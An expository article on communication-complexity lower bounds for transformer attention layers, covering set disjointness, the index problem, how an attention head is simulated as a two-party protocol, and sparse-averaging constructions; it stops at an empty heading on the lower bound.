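# Communication-complexity lower bounds for transformers and what they imply for embedding size

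## Attention layers, their size, and the two-party communication model

A transformer is a neural network that turns each token in a sequence (a word, piece of a word or other symbol) into a vector of numbers, then updates those vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now use it. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward step, which most papers call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately.

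Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function when each holds only part of the input. It applies to transformers because the information a token receives from the others in a layer must fit into a limited number of values, each with limited precision. If a task needs more bits than that, no layer of that size can perform it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) used this idea in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* to prove that certain tasks require a large transformer, and some later work follows their method.

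### One attention head

Let n be the input length, the number of tokens the transformer reads, and let x₁, …, xₙ be their vectors. An attention head has three matrices, which turn each vector xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of query i with key j gives a score for how much token j should count in the update of token i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values:

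$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

Here d is the embedding dimension, the number of coordinates in each query, key and value vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. That matters for training and not for what a head can compute, so Sanford and colleagues drop the factor. (The query matrix can absorb it.)

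An attention head can lose information about the values it combines. For example, take three tokens and d = 1, and suppose the scores for the third token are 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the three values are 10, 4 and 1, the head returns about 8.4. The third token's MLP receives only this number, which many other triples of values would also have produced.

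In full attention, the sum runs over all n tokens. In causal attention, which decoder-only language models use, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a compendium of hand-built transformers, defines this in the usual way, by setting the score to minus infinity whenever j comes after i so that the weight becomes zero. The two kinds of attention coincide for the last token in a one-layer model, since every other token comes before it, so a one-layer lower bound that concerns only the last output holds for both.

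### Heads, layers and the size product

A layer runs H heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the H outputs and multiply the result by one more matrix, while Sanford and colleagues add the outputs. The difference is small, because multiplying a concatenation by a matrix is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results. A transformer stacks L such layers. The vector that represents a token between layers has a length called the model dimension, which in practice is usually about H times d.

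The literature has no common notation. For example, Vaswani and colleagues use N for the number of layers, while Sanford and colleagues use it for the input length.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Sanford and colleagues, 2023 | Vaswani and colleagues | Base model of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | n | N | n | varies |
| Embedding dimension of a head | d | m | d_k | 64 |
| Heads per layer | H | H | h | 8 |
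| Layers | L | D | N | 6 |
| Bits of precision | p | p | none | – |
| Model dimension | about Hd | also m | d_model | 512 |

The last row needs care because the theoretical model uses m for both the size of the vectors inside a layer and the size of a single head's queries and keys. In a real model, these sizes differ by a factor of H.

The precision p is the number of bits used to store each number. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines a transformer as using p bits if rounding its embeddings, queries, keys, values and head outputs to p bits leaves its behaviour unchanged. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) lets p grow in proportion to log n, citing the use of low-precision arithmetic in practice. Writing down a position in the input also takes about log₂ n bits,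 which is 11 bits for an input of 2,048 tokens.

Multiply the three quantities and the result is the size product, Hdp. It counts the bits that the heads of one layer deliver to one token: H heads, d numbers from each, p bits per number. For the 2017 base model at 16 bits per number, that makes 8 × 64 × 16 = 8,192 bits. Most of the lower bounds in this field say that Hdp must be at least some function of n. (Getting from this count to a rigorous protocol takes some work, because every token influences the denominator of the softmax.)

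Hsu (2023), in *Representational strengths and limitations of transformers*, a talk on the joint 2023 paper, classifies tasks by how the required size grows with the input length n. A task is easy if the required size grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and hard if it grows at least as fast as some fixed power. A small transformer is one whose size product stays in the easy range, which includes the cube of log n but not the square root of n. At a particular length, a size in the easy range can still be larger than one in the hard range. At a million tokens, the cube of the base-2 logarithm is nearly 8,000, while the square root is 1,000.

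### Why the MLP may compute anything

The MLP in Vaswani and colleagues' transformer has two linear maps with a simple nonlinearity between them and an inner width of 2,048. Sanford and colleagues instead let the MLP be any function from p-bit vectors to p-bit vectors, with no limit on its width or on how hard the function is to compute. Their model limits only the exchange of information between tokens.

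They give two reasons. The first is universal approximation, the classical result that a feed-forward network with enough units can approximate any reasonable function. The second is the dimensions of large models at the time. The largest GPT-3 model had an input length of 2,048, an embedding dimension of 128 per head and MLPs with a 12,288-dimensional parameterisation, and GPT-4 accepted inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Input length was growing quickly while d stayed small, so communication between tokens looked like the limiting factor. Whether this still holds when all the heads of a real model are counted is a separate question. Input lengths have kept growing, and in 2025 Yang and colleagues wrote of sequences in the millions.

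Assuming an all-powerful MLP also makes lower bounds more general, because a bound proved under that assumption holds for every transformer with an ordinary MLP. Constructions may not carry over in the same way, since a transformer that solves a task with an arbitrary MLP might need an absurdly large one in practice. Yang and colleagues also warn that if a construction may depend on the input length without any constraint, it can decide undecidable problems, which no computer program can solve. This is a reason to read upper bounds in this model with some suspicion, but it does not affect the lower bounds.

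Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones, shows how much the assumption of an unrestricted MLP matters. With such an MLP after attention, one head with d = 1 and about log₂ n bits of precision is enough. The head gives every bit equal weight and returns the fraction of ones, and the MLP then computes whether the count is odd. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that a one-layer model with only a linear read-out needs exactly n heads for n-bit parity, even with unlimited embedding dimension and precision. Their lower bound allows any vector as the embedding of each bit and position, so adding an unlimited MLP before the attention step does not reduce the number of heads.

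The MLP also has to change with the input length for this trick to work. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a theorem by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that no fixed one-layer softmax transformer computes parity, even with an MLP.

The assumption also limits how large the lower bounds in this model can be. Suppose d = n. Let the value vector of token j hold that token's content in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, and let the head weight all tokens equally. The output is then a single vector containing the entire input divided by n, and the MLP can compute any function of it. Sanford and colleagues note in the logarithmic-depth paper that embeddings this wide make the architecture trivial. For tokens that are single bits, a size product of about n log n therefore suffices for every task, and no lower bound in this model can be much larger than n.

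### Two parties and a transcript

In Yao's model, two people, Alice and Bob, want to compute f(x, y). Alice knows x and Bob knows y. They agree on a protocol beforehand, then take turns sending bits. Each message may depend only on the sender's input and the messages so far. Alice and Bob can do unlimited computation, and only the bits they send are counted. Roughgarden's (2015) lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, define the cost of a protocol as the largest number of bits it sends on any input. The communication complexity of f is the lowest cost of any protocol that always computes f correctly.

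Alice and Bob's unlimited local computation corresponds to the unlimited MLP, and the bits they exchange correspond to the size product. A function that looks complicated can therefore be useless for proving bounds if it requires little communication. Parity is the standard example, since Alice can send the parity of her half and Bob can combine it with his own, which takes one bit however long the input is.

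Write the complete sequence of messages on a given input as the transcript. The transcript fixes the answer. Nearly every proof in the subject uses one fact about transcripts, which Roughgarden calls closure under "mix and match":

*If the inputs (x, y) and (x′, y′) produce the same transcript, then so do the crossed inputs (x, y′) and (x′, y).*

To see this, suppose the protocol runs on (x, y′) and the messages so far match the common transcript. If it is Alice's turn, she holds x and sees the same history as on (x, y), so she sends the same bit. If it is Bob's turn, he holds y′ and sees the same history as on (x′, y′), so he also sends the same bit. By induction, the whole transcript is the same. The same argument applies to (x′, y).

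### Set disjointness needs n bits

In the set disjointness problem, Alice holds a set S and Bob a set T, both subsets of {1, …, n}, and they must decide whether the sets share an element. Here n counts possible elements, not tokens, and each reduction to transformers converts between the two differently. Alice can always send her whole set as n bits, one per element, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee using fewer.

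For every subset S, consider the input in which Alice holds S and Bob holds its complement. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and the right answer on all of them is "disjoint". Suppose two of them, from different subsets S and T, produced the same transcript. By the crossing fact, the inputs (S, complement of T) and (T, complement of S) would also produce that transcript and get the answer "disjoint". But since S and T differ, some element lies in exactly one of them. If it lies in S, then S and the complement of T share it. If it lies in T, then T and the complement of S share it. Either way, the protocol gives a wrong answer on a crossed input.

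The 2ⁿ inputs therefore need 2ⁿ different transcripts. A protocol that never sends more than c bits has at most 2ᶜ transcripts, so c must be at least n.

We can check the case n = 3 by hand. The eight subsets give eight inputs. A protocol that sends at most two bits has at most four transcripts, so two of the inputs must share a transcript. Suppose that in one of them Alice holds {1} and Bob holds {2, 3}. For each possible partner, the table lists a crossed input on which the protocol fails.

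| Alice's set | Bob's set | A crossed input that the protocol gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {1, 2, 3} | Alice {1}, Bob {1, 2, 3}: both hold 1 |
| {2} | {1, 3} | Alice {1}, Bob {1, 3}: both hold 1 |
| {3} | {1, 2} | Alice {1}, Bob {1, 2}: both hold 1 |
| {1, 2} | {3} | Alice {1, 2}, Bob {2, 3}: both hold 2 |
| {1, 3} | {2} | Alice {1, 3}, Bob {2, 3}: both hold 3 |
| {2, 3} | {1} | Alice {1}, Bob {1}: both hold 1 |
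| {1, 2, 3} | ∅ | Alice {1, 2, 3}, Bob {2, 3}: both hold 2 and 3 |

In the row for {1, 2}, one of the two crossings gives Alice and Bob sets that intersect, and the proof needs only one such crossing. The other gives Alice {1} and Bob {3}, which are disjoint. The same check works from any other starting subset, so two bits are too few. Three bits are also too few if the transcript must reveal the answer, because all eight transcripts would mean "disjoint" and the protocol needs at least one more for inputs where the sets intersect. Four bits are enough, since Alice can send her set in three bits and Bob can announce the answer in one.

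Sanford and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, define DISJ(a, b) as the maximum of aᵢbᵢ over all positions i, where a and b are the bit strings that encode the two sets. Their DISJ therefore equals 1 when the sets *intersect*, whereas Roughgarden's equals 1 when they are disjoint, as the name suggests. The choice doesn't affect the mathematics, since either party can flip the final bit without further communication, but a reader who misses the difference will get every reduction backwards.

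### The index problem and one-way messages

In the one-way version of the model, only one party may send a message. In the index problem, for example, Alice holds a string of n bits and Bob holds a position i. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then output the bit at position i. Alice does not know i, and the lower bound on her message is n bits, so she can do no better than send the whole string.

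The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Alice might hold any of 2ⁿ strings, but there are only 2ⁿ − 1 messages of at most n − 1 bits, counting the empty one. If she never sends more than n − 1 bits, two different strings lead to the same message. Those strings differ at some position. When Bob holds that position, he sees the same message and index for both strings, so he gives the same answer and is wrong for one of them.

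The lower bound for the index problem depends on communication being one-way, from Alice to Bob. If Bob may speak first, he sends his position in about log₂ n bits and Alice replies with the bit. For a string of a million bits, that takes 21 bits instead of a million. The index problem therefore gives a useful bound only when information flows one way, for instance from the earlier tokens to the last one. Disjointness is harder to use but safer, because its n-bit bound holds however many messages Alice and Bob exchange.

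### Protocols that may make mistakes

Both bounds so far apply to deterministic protocols that are correct on every input. A trained network is seldom correct on every input, so it matters whether the bounds still hold when Alice and Bob may err. In a randomised protocol, they share random coin flips and must be correct with probability at least 2/3 on each input.

For some problems, the bound is much weaker for randomized protocols. In the equality problem, Alice and Bob must decide whether their n-bit strings are identical. Deterministic protocols need n bits, by the same crossing argument applied to the inputs (x, x), but a constant number of bits is enough with shared coins if occasional errors are allowed. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) uses the deterministic bound, reducing equality on m-bit strings to a one-layer transformer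 with a single head and one-dimensional values. The resulting protocol uses 2p bits, so the head's precision p must be at least m/2 bits. This bound applies to a transformer that never errs, and it probably implies little about one that errs occasionally.

The lower bounds for disjointness and index are more robust to randomisation. Randomised protocols for disjointness also need a number of bits proportional to n, even if the parties can exchange any number of messages. Roughgarden credits this theorem, which is hard to prove, to Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger and to Razborov, both in 1992, and considers it the one result from the field to remember.

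The randomised bound for index, which holds for one-way messages, is easier to prove. For each message Alice might send, Bob's answers for all n positions form an n-bit string. If the message has at most n/10 bits, there are at most 2^(n/10) such answer strings. Once n is about 300 or more, at least half of all n-bit strings differ from every answer string in at least a quarter of the positions. So if Alice's string and Bob's position are picked at random, Bob errs with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

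That last sentence concerns a deterministic protocol on random inputs, the form that matters for transformers, because a transformer with fixed weights and no sampling is deterministic. Yao proved that the two forms are equivalent: a problem is hard for randomised protocols exactly when some distribution of inputs makes every deterministic protocol with little communication err often. Uniformly random inputs are hard for index but not for disjointness, because two random subsets of {1, …, n} are disjoint with probability only (3/4)ⁿ, about 0.3 per cent at n = 20, so a protocol that sends nothing and always answers "intersecting" is almost always right. In Razborov's hard inputs for disjointness, each party holds exactly n/4 elements, and the two sets share either none or exactly one.

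### What a lower bound says about training

A representational lower bound is a proof that no setting of the weights in a model of a given size solves a task. Because training only selects a setting of the weights, the bound holds regardless of the data, the optimiser or the length of the run.

The basic version of the bound shows only that a model below it fails on at least one input, which may be as odd as Razborov's pairs of sets. Such a model could still do well on the inputs it meets in practice. A bound also guarantees nothing about larger models. If a task needs a size product of n, a model with a size product of 10n may be able to represent a solution that gradient descent never finds. Hsu notes on a slide in his talk that the results concern representation and include no direct analysis of learning or generalisation. Sanford and colleagues describe their 2023 work as purely approximation-theoretic,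 apart from a preliminary experiment in an appendix.

Evidence about learning has to come from experiments. In the induction heads task, a model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. Sanford and colleagues, in their 2024 note on this task, prove that one layer needs a size product proportional to n, while two small layers suffice. They also report that Bietti and colleagues had already found one-layer transformers hard to train on the task, under a particular model of the data, and had succeeded with two layers. The lower bound would lead one to expect the difficulty with one layer, at least for long inputs. The success with two layers does not follow from the theory, which proves that a two-layer solution exists but not that training will find it.

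## How an attention layer becomes a communication protocol

The lower bounds come from proofs by contradiction. Suppose a small one-layer transformer solves some task. Alice and Bob each hold a set, and both know the transformer's weights. Each writes some of the input tokens based on their own set, and together they compute the transformer's answer by exchanging about as many bits as its attention heads can carry. If the answer reveals whether their sets share an element, they have solved set disjointness, which requires at least as many bits as there are possible elements.

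Deciding whether any token occurs twice is one such task. For each possible element j, Alice writes the token sⱼ if j is in her set and a filler token yⱼ otherwise. Bob does the same for his set, but with a different filler token, zⱼ. Some token then occurs twice exactly when the sets intersect. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, use this encoding to prove a bound for counting.

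### The simulation

Pick the position at which the transformer must give its answer, and call the token there the reading token. For now, assume that Alice and Bob both know this token. They divide the other tokens between them. In a single head, let q be the reading token's query. The head's output for that token is a fraction, and both halves of the fraction split into a part for each party:

$$c=\frac{F_A+F_B}{Z_A+Z_B},\qquad F_A=\sum_{j\in A}e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j,\qquad Z_A=\sum_{j\in A}e^{q\cdot k_j}$$

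Here A is the set of Alice's tokens, and F_B and Z_B are the same sums over Bob's tokens and the reading token. F_A has d coordinates and Z_A is a single number. The protocol has four steps.

1. Alice computes the keys and values of her own tokens. Any MLP before the attention step works on one token at a time, so she needs nothing from Bob.
2. For each head, Alice sends F_A, which takes dp bits, and Z_A, which takes p bits.
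3. Bob computes F_B and Z_B, adds Alice's numbers and divides. He now has the exact output of every head.
4. Bob applies the final MLP, however complicated it is, and obtains the answer.

In the earlier three-token head, with scores 2, 0 and 0 and values 10, 4 and 1, Alice holds the first token and Bob holds the other two. She sends F_A = 73.9 and Z_A = 7.39. Bob adds his own parts, 5 and 2, and divides 78.9 by 9.39 to get 8.4, the head's output.

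The total cost is H(dp + p) = H(d + 1)p bits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) presents the protocol in this form. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) reaches the same count and rounds it up to 2Hdp, which is why most theorems include only the product Hdp.

The simulation works because each exponential depends only on the query and one key. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove a version for every possible division of the input between Alice and Bob. Their protocol for recurrent networks, which read tokens one by one and keep a fixed-size memory, requires Alice to hold the beginning of the sequence and Bob the rest.

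The denominator adds only p bits per head, but a transformer can use them. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) study one head with one-dimensional values, for which the protocol sends 2p bits. They construct a layer that compares two strings of 2p − 1 bits at precision p, using the numerator for the first half of the strings and the denominator for the second. They also prove that precision p − 1 is not enough. The protocol's bit count is therefore almost exactly right for this task, though the construction needs padding tokens and a promise that the first string, read as a number, is no larger than the second.

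### When Alice does not know the query

When the reading token depends on Bob's input, Alice needs its query vectors to compute her sums, so Bob first sends them to her as d numbers for each head. This adds Hdp bits, for a total of H(2d + 1)p.

It also makes the communication two-way, so the lower bound for the index problem no longer applies. Small layers can indeed solve some lookup tasks. Bhattamishra and colleagues study one in which the last token gives a position and the model must output the token at that position. They construct a one-layer transformer that does this with an embedding dimension and precision proportional to log n. The last token's query carries the position to all the earlier tokens, as Bob would send his index to Alice. A recurrent network needs about n bits of memory for the same task, because it has to store the sequence before it reads which position to output.

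A proof based on the index problem must therefore keep Bob's index out of the query. Sanford and colleagues do this in their 2024 note on induction heads by using a fixed question mark as the reading token. Bob marks his index in his earlier tokens, which alternate with Alice's.

### A layer with 80 bits

In a layer with H = 2 heads, dimension d = 4 and p = 8 bits per number, Alice sends four numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator of each head. That takes 40 bits per head, or 80 in total. Disjointness on 200 elements needs at least 200 bits, so the layer cannot decide whether a sequence of 400 tokens and a reading token contains a repeat. If Alice must first receive the query, the total rises to 144 bits, which is still less than 200.

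The argument stops excluding the layer once H(d + 1)p reaches 200, and there are several ways to get there.

| Change to the layer | H | d | p | H(d + 1)p in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| More heads | 5 | 4 | 8 | 200 |
| Larger embedding | 2 | 12 | 8 | 208 |
| Higher precision | 2 | 4 | 20 | 200 |

The proof bounds only the product of embedding dimension, number of heads and precision. Saying that a task "needs a large embedding dimension" is therefore a claim about models with a fixed number of heads and fixed precision. The bound also barely distinguishes one wide head from many narrow ones, because they communicate nearly the same number of bits. At 16-bit precision, eight heads of dimension 64 give 8,320 bits and one head of dimension 512 gives 8,208.

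However, reaching the threshold does not mean that the layer can solve the task, and a transformer cannot always replace one resource with another. For example, computing parity with a linear read-out takes one head per input bit, which Rajaraman and colleagues prove without counting bits. If k heads read k + 1 bits, multiplying out the k denominators turns the layer's decision into a sum of terms. Each term is a product of k factors, and each factor depends on at most one input bit. Each term is therefore independent of at least one of the k + 1 bits, while parity depends on all of them. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that any function that k heads can compute needs only a dimension and precision bounded in terms of k, the alphabet and the input length, so increasing either beyond its bound adds nothing.

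Peng and colleagues give another reason to think the true limits are stricter. The communication bound lets Alice encode her input however she likes, but an attention head makes her send one particular pair of sums, which is probably a poor code for most purposes. They suggest developing a version of communication complexity for parties with limited computing power, which might give stronger bounds.

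### Rounding the partial sums

The count of 80 bits assumes that F_A and Z_A fit into p bits per number. This holds by assumption in the models of Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, where the whole attention computation runs at p bits. Sanford and colleagues' definition in the 2024 note limits only the embeddings and the heads' outputs to p bits, and partial sums can be much larger than either. For example, a score of 100 contributes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to the denominator, a number with 145 binary digits.

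In an appendix to that note, Sanford and colleagues solve the problem by having Alice send r = F_A/Z_A and s = ln Z_A for each head instead. The quantity r is a weighted average of her values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and s is roughly her largest score. In the three-token example, she sends 10 and 2 instead of 73.9 and 7.39. Bob recovers F_A as r·eˢ.

Suppose rounding changes each of these numbers by at most ε. If the values are no larger than 2ᵖ, Bob's result for each coordinate is off by at most (1.5 × 2ᵖ + 1)ε. Alice rounds to 3p binary places, so ε = 2⁻³ᵖ, and the error stays below 2⁻ᵖ, the accuracy needed for the head's output. At p = 8, the error is at most about 0.00002, while the allowed error is about 0.004.

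This rigour increases the number of bits by a constant factor. Alice now sends at least 24 bits per number instead of 8, so the example takes at least 240 bits, and the argument no longer rules out the layer for 200 elements. A proof under this definition needs a somewhat larger set. Bhattamishra and colleagues account for rounding differently, using 3Hd(p + log n) bits, or about 400 for the example with its 401 tokens. Because of these constants, the theorems usually say that Hdp must grow in proportion to n and give no exact threshold.

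In their 2023 bound for triple matching, Sanford and colleagues use a longer protocol. Alice sends the logarithm of her partial denominator, and Bob adds his part and returns the logarithm of the full one. Alice then divides her part of the weighted sum by the full denominator and sends the result. They allow on the order of p log log n bits for each number, so their theorem gives a slightly weaker bound, requiring Hdp to be at least proportional to n/log log n instead of n.

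The log log term comes from the size of the sums. A sum of n exponentials can be up to n times its largest term, so its logarithm can exceed the largest score by up to ln n, and writing a number that large takes about log log n bits. The loss is small, since log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.3 at a million tokens, and a more careful count avoids it by adding these bits to p instead of multiplying p by them. Yehudai and colleagues use the same longer protocol and mention an H log log n term, but omit it from their theorem for readability.

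### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that Hdp must be large depends on five premises.

1. **The model has one attention layer.** After the first layer, each token's vector may mix information from both parties, so neither can compute its share of the next layer's sums alone. They would have to run the simulation for every token. With 401 tokens at 80 bits each, that is 32,080 bits, far more than the 200 that Alice would need to send her whole set, so there is no contradiction. Chen and colleagues get bounds for several layers of causal attention by a different argument.

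2. **The answer appears at one position.** Each further position at which the parties need an output adds to the cost. This is one way to see why chain of thought helps, since every token that the model writes gives it another attention step. Peng and colleagues simulate R written tokens with 2RH(d + 1)p bits. For the example layer, two written tokens already allow 320 bits.

3. **Precision is finite.** A single number with unlimited digits could hold Alice's entire set, so the bit count would limit nothing. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), researchers widely regard unlimited precision as unrealistic, but a constant number of bits is too few, because a head could not spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs. With the usual compromise, a precision proportional to log n, a bound of n on the size product means that Hd must be at least about n/log n. Bounds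 that hold at unlimited precision need other methods.

4. **The model is right on every input.** If it may err, the proof must start from a problem that stays hard when the parties may err too. Peng and colleagues do this for function composition, in which the prompt lists the values of two functions and asks for the result of applying one after the other. If the function applied last is uniformly random on m elements, writing it down takes m log₂ m bits, and a layer that carries R bits fewer errs with probability at least R/(3m log₂ m). For m = 64, the function takes 384 bits. The 80-bit layer falls short by 304 and must fail on at least 26 per cent of random prompts. The randomness matters, since a function with the same value everywhere would take only a few bits to describe.

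5. **The task encodes a hard problem, with each token depending on one party's input.** Suppose instead that token j showed both whether Alice's set contains j and whether Bob's does. The first MLP could then check each element separately, and one head with d = 1 could average the results. About log₂ n bits of precision would be enough to tell zero from 1/n. The information is the same as before, but the task has become easy because no token has to learn anything from another until the final average. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), which contains a recent reduction from the index problem, therefore includes an explicit check that the embeddings of Alice's tokens do not depend on Bob's index.

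Chakrabarti and colleagues' experiments illustrate the fourth premise. They trained one-layer transformers with two heads and d = 4 to decide whether two strings were equal, then reduced the precision. At 8 bits, H(d + 1)p is 80, so no such layer can be right on all pairs of 100-bit strings. The models still averaged 94 per cent accuracy at that length, where guessing gives 50. At 4 bits, the product is 40, so the bound does not rule out perfect accuracy on 15-bit strings, but the models reached only 72 per cent. Chakrabarti and colleagues consider the results consistent with their theory, and accuracy did fall as precision fell, but the models did not begin to fail at the threshold. This is unsurprising, because protocols that may make occasional mistakes can decide equality with little communication.

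### Sending only a query vector

A shorter protocol works if Alice's whole input fits into the reading token. Sanford and colleagues used this protocol in 2023 for sparse averaging, where each token names q positions and the model must average the numbers stored there. Alice encodes her set in the positions the reading token names, and Bob encodes his in the stored numbers. Alice sends the query vector, which takes dp bits for one head. Bob knows every other token, so he can compute the scores, the softmax and the average.

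Strictly, Bob also needs the reading token's own key and value, because that token is part of the sum. This raises the communication to at most 3dp bits per head. In the example layer, the query vectors take 64 bits and all three sets of vectors take 192, still less than 200.

The protocol uses only slightly fewer than (d + 1)p bits, but it also avoids the rounding problem, because Alice sends no partial sums, only vectors that already have p bits per coordinate in the model. Sanford and colleagues' bound for sparse averaging therefore has no log log factor, and a single head needs dp to be at least proportional to q. The bound also holds for a transformer with error up to 1/(2q). The correct average is −1 if the sets are disjoint and at least −1 + 2/q otherwise, so Bob can still tell the two cases apart.

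## Sparse averaging: a task whose sparsity sets the embedding dimension

In the q-sparse averaging task, token i carries a vector zᵢ, a list yᵢ of q positions in the input, and its own position i. The model must output, at every token, the average of the vectors at the listed positions:

$$\text{output}_i=\frac1q\sum_{j\in y_i} z_j$$

Sanford and colleagues introduced the task in their 2023 paper to isolate what an attention head does well. Each token combines information from a small number q of other tokens, where q is called the sparsity. The input determines which tokens these are, and they can be anywhere in it. When q = 1, the task is a lookup.

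Each vector has r coordinates and length at most 1. A model solves the task to accuracy ε if its output is within distance ε of the correct average at every token of every input. Sanford and colleagues prove that one head can reach any accuracy with d proportional to r + q log n. They also prove that if dp is below some constant times q, no single head reaches accuracy 1/(2q). The embedding dimension a head needs therefore depends much more on how many tokens it must read at once than on the length of the input.

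### Random signs as keys

To solve the task, a head must give each listed position a weight close to 1/q and every other position a weight close to zero. The value of token j is zⱼ, so d must be at least r. The key of token j depends only on its position. It is a vector uⱼ of k coordinates, each +1/√k or −1/√k, with signs that Sanford and colleagues draw at random once and keep for all inputs. Every key has length 1, and the dot product of two different keys is usually around 1/√k in size, because it is a sum of k random terms that mostly cancel.

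The query for a list should have a dot product of exactly 1 with each listed key and at most 1/2 with every other key. The sum of the listed keys is the obvious candidate, and it works for a typical list. But the head has to handle every list, including one made up of the q keys that correlate best with some unlisted key. Among n random keys, the best correlations are around √(2 ln n / k), so the unlisted key's dot product with the query can reach about q√(2 ln n / k). Keeping that below 1/2 requires k of about 8q² ln n.

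A 2005 lemma by Candès and Tao gives a better query. It comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Roughly, their proof starts from a least-squares solution and repeatedly cancels the scores of the few unlisted keys that came out too high. The resulting query has length at most 2√q, and k proportional to q log n is enough for all lists at once.

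The softmax must then give nearly all the weight to the listed positions, which score 1, and almost none to the unlisted positions, which score at most 1/2. To do this, the head multiplies every query by α. Each listed position contributes e^α to the denominator, and all the unlisted positions together contribute at most n·e^(α/2), so their share of the weight is at most (n/q)·e^(−α/2). Sanford and colleagues choose α to be about 2 ln(4n/ε), which makes the share at most ε/(4q). For 1,000 tokens, q = 4 and ε = 0.1, α is 22 and the 996 unlisted positions together receive at most 0.42 per cent of the weight.

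Rounding the queries to finite precision makes the listed scores slightly unequal. Up to a constant factor, log((q/ε) log n) bits per number are enough to keep the error within ε.

Most of the computation in this construction happens before the attention step, in the MLP that turns a list into its query. Sanford and colleagues implement this MLP as a look-up table with one entry per list, which means about 41 billion entries for 1,000 tokens and q = 4. A practical network could compute the query instead. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the least-squares solution as the query, which requires only the q listed keys and solving a system of q linear equations. Its main theorem treats q as a constant.

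### Keys on a curve

With unlimited precision, the factor log n disappears, and d proportional to r + q is enough. Sanford and colleagues take the keys from a curve. The token at position t gets the key (t, t², …, t^(2q)), so its dot product with any query is a polynomial in t. For a given list, consider

$$P(t)=-\prod_{j\in y}(t-j)^2$$

This polynomial has degree 2q. It is zero at the listed positions and at most −1 at all the others, because a nonzero product of squared whole numbers is at least 1. The query consists of the coefficients of t, t² and so on. It can leave out the constant term, which would add the same amount to every score and so would not affect the softmax. (Sanford and colleagues keep the constant and give each key one extra coordinate for it.)

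For example, with five tokens and the list {2, 3}, expanding −(t − 2)²(t − 3)² gives −t⁴ + 10t³ − 37t² + 60t − 36, so the query is (60, −37, 10, −1).

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Weight if the query is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 32 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | (2, 4, 8, 16) | 36 | 0.491 | 0.4998 |
| 3 | (3, 9, 27, 81) | 36 | 0.491 | 0.4998 |
| 4 | (4, 16, 64, 256) | 32 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
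| 5 | (5, 25, 125, 625) | 0 | 0.000 | 0.0000 |

The keys are the corners of a cyclic polytope, a many-dimensional convex solid in which every set of q corners forms a face. The query for a list points outward from the face formed by that list's keys. This is hard to picture because in three dimensions, every convex solid with flat faces and more than four corners has two corners with no edge between them. In four dimensions, a convex solid can have any number of corners with an edge joining every pair.

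The precision, rather than the embedding dimension, now depends on n. For q = 4 and 1,000 tokens, the largest key coordinate is 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, which takes 80 bits to store. In general it takes about 2q log₂ n bits, so this construction uses more bits per key than the random signs do.

A result about search engines shows that the logarithm has to return once the scores need a reasonable gap. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study systems that represent documents and queries as vectors of length 1 and return the k documents with the highest dot products. Documents play the role of keys here. Suppose that for every set of k documents, some query scores all of them at least 2γ above all the others. Then

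$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

This is because queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and a sphere in d dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that far apart.

In Sanford and colleagues' construction with random signs, the gap is 1/2 for a query of length at most 2√q. Scaling the query to length 1 leaves a gap of at least 1/(4√q), so γ = 1/(8√q). For q = 4, any set of keys with a gap that wide needs at least 9 dimensions for 1,000 tokens and 19 for a million. The curve needs 8 dimensions however many tokens there are, but its gaps are tiny relative to the lengths of its vectors.

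Gradient descent does not seem to find solutions like the curve. Weller and colleagues optimised the document and query vectors directly, with no text and no model, to try to make every pair of documents the top two results for some query. Four dimensions are enough in principle for any number of documents. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) work, and they all have the same length, so they can be rescaled to meet the experiment's length requirement. The optimiser needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents.

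### The lower bound

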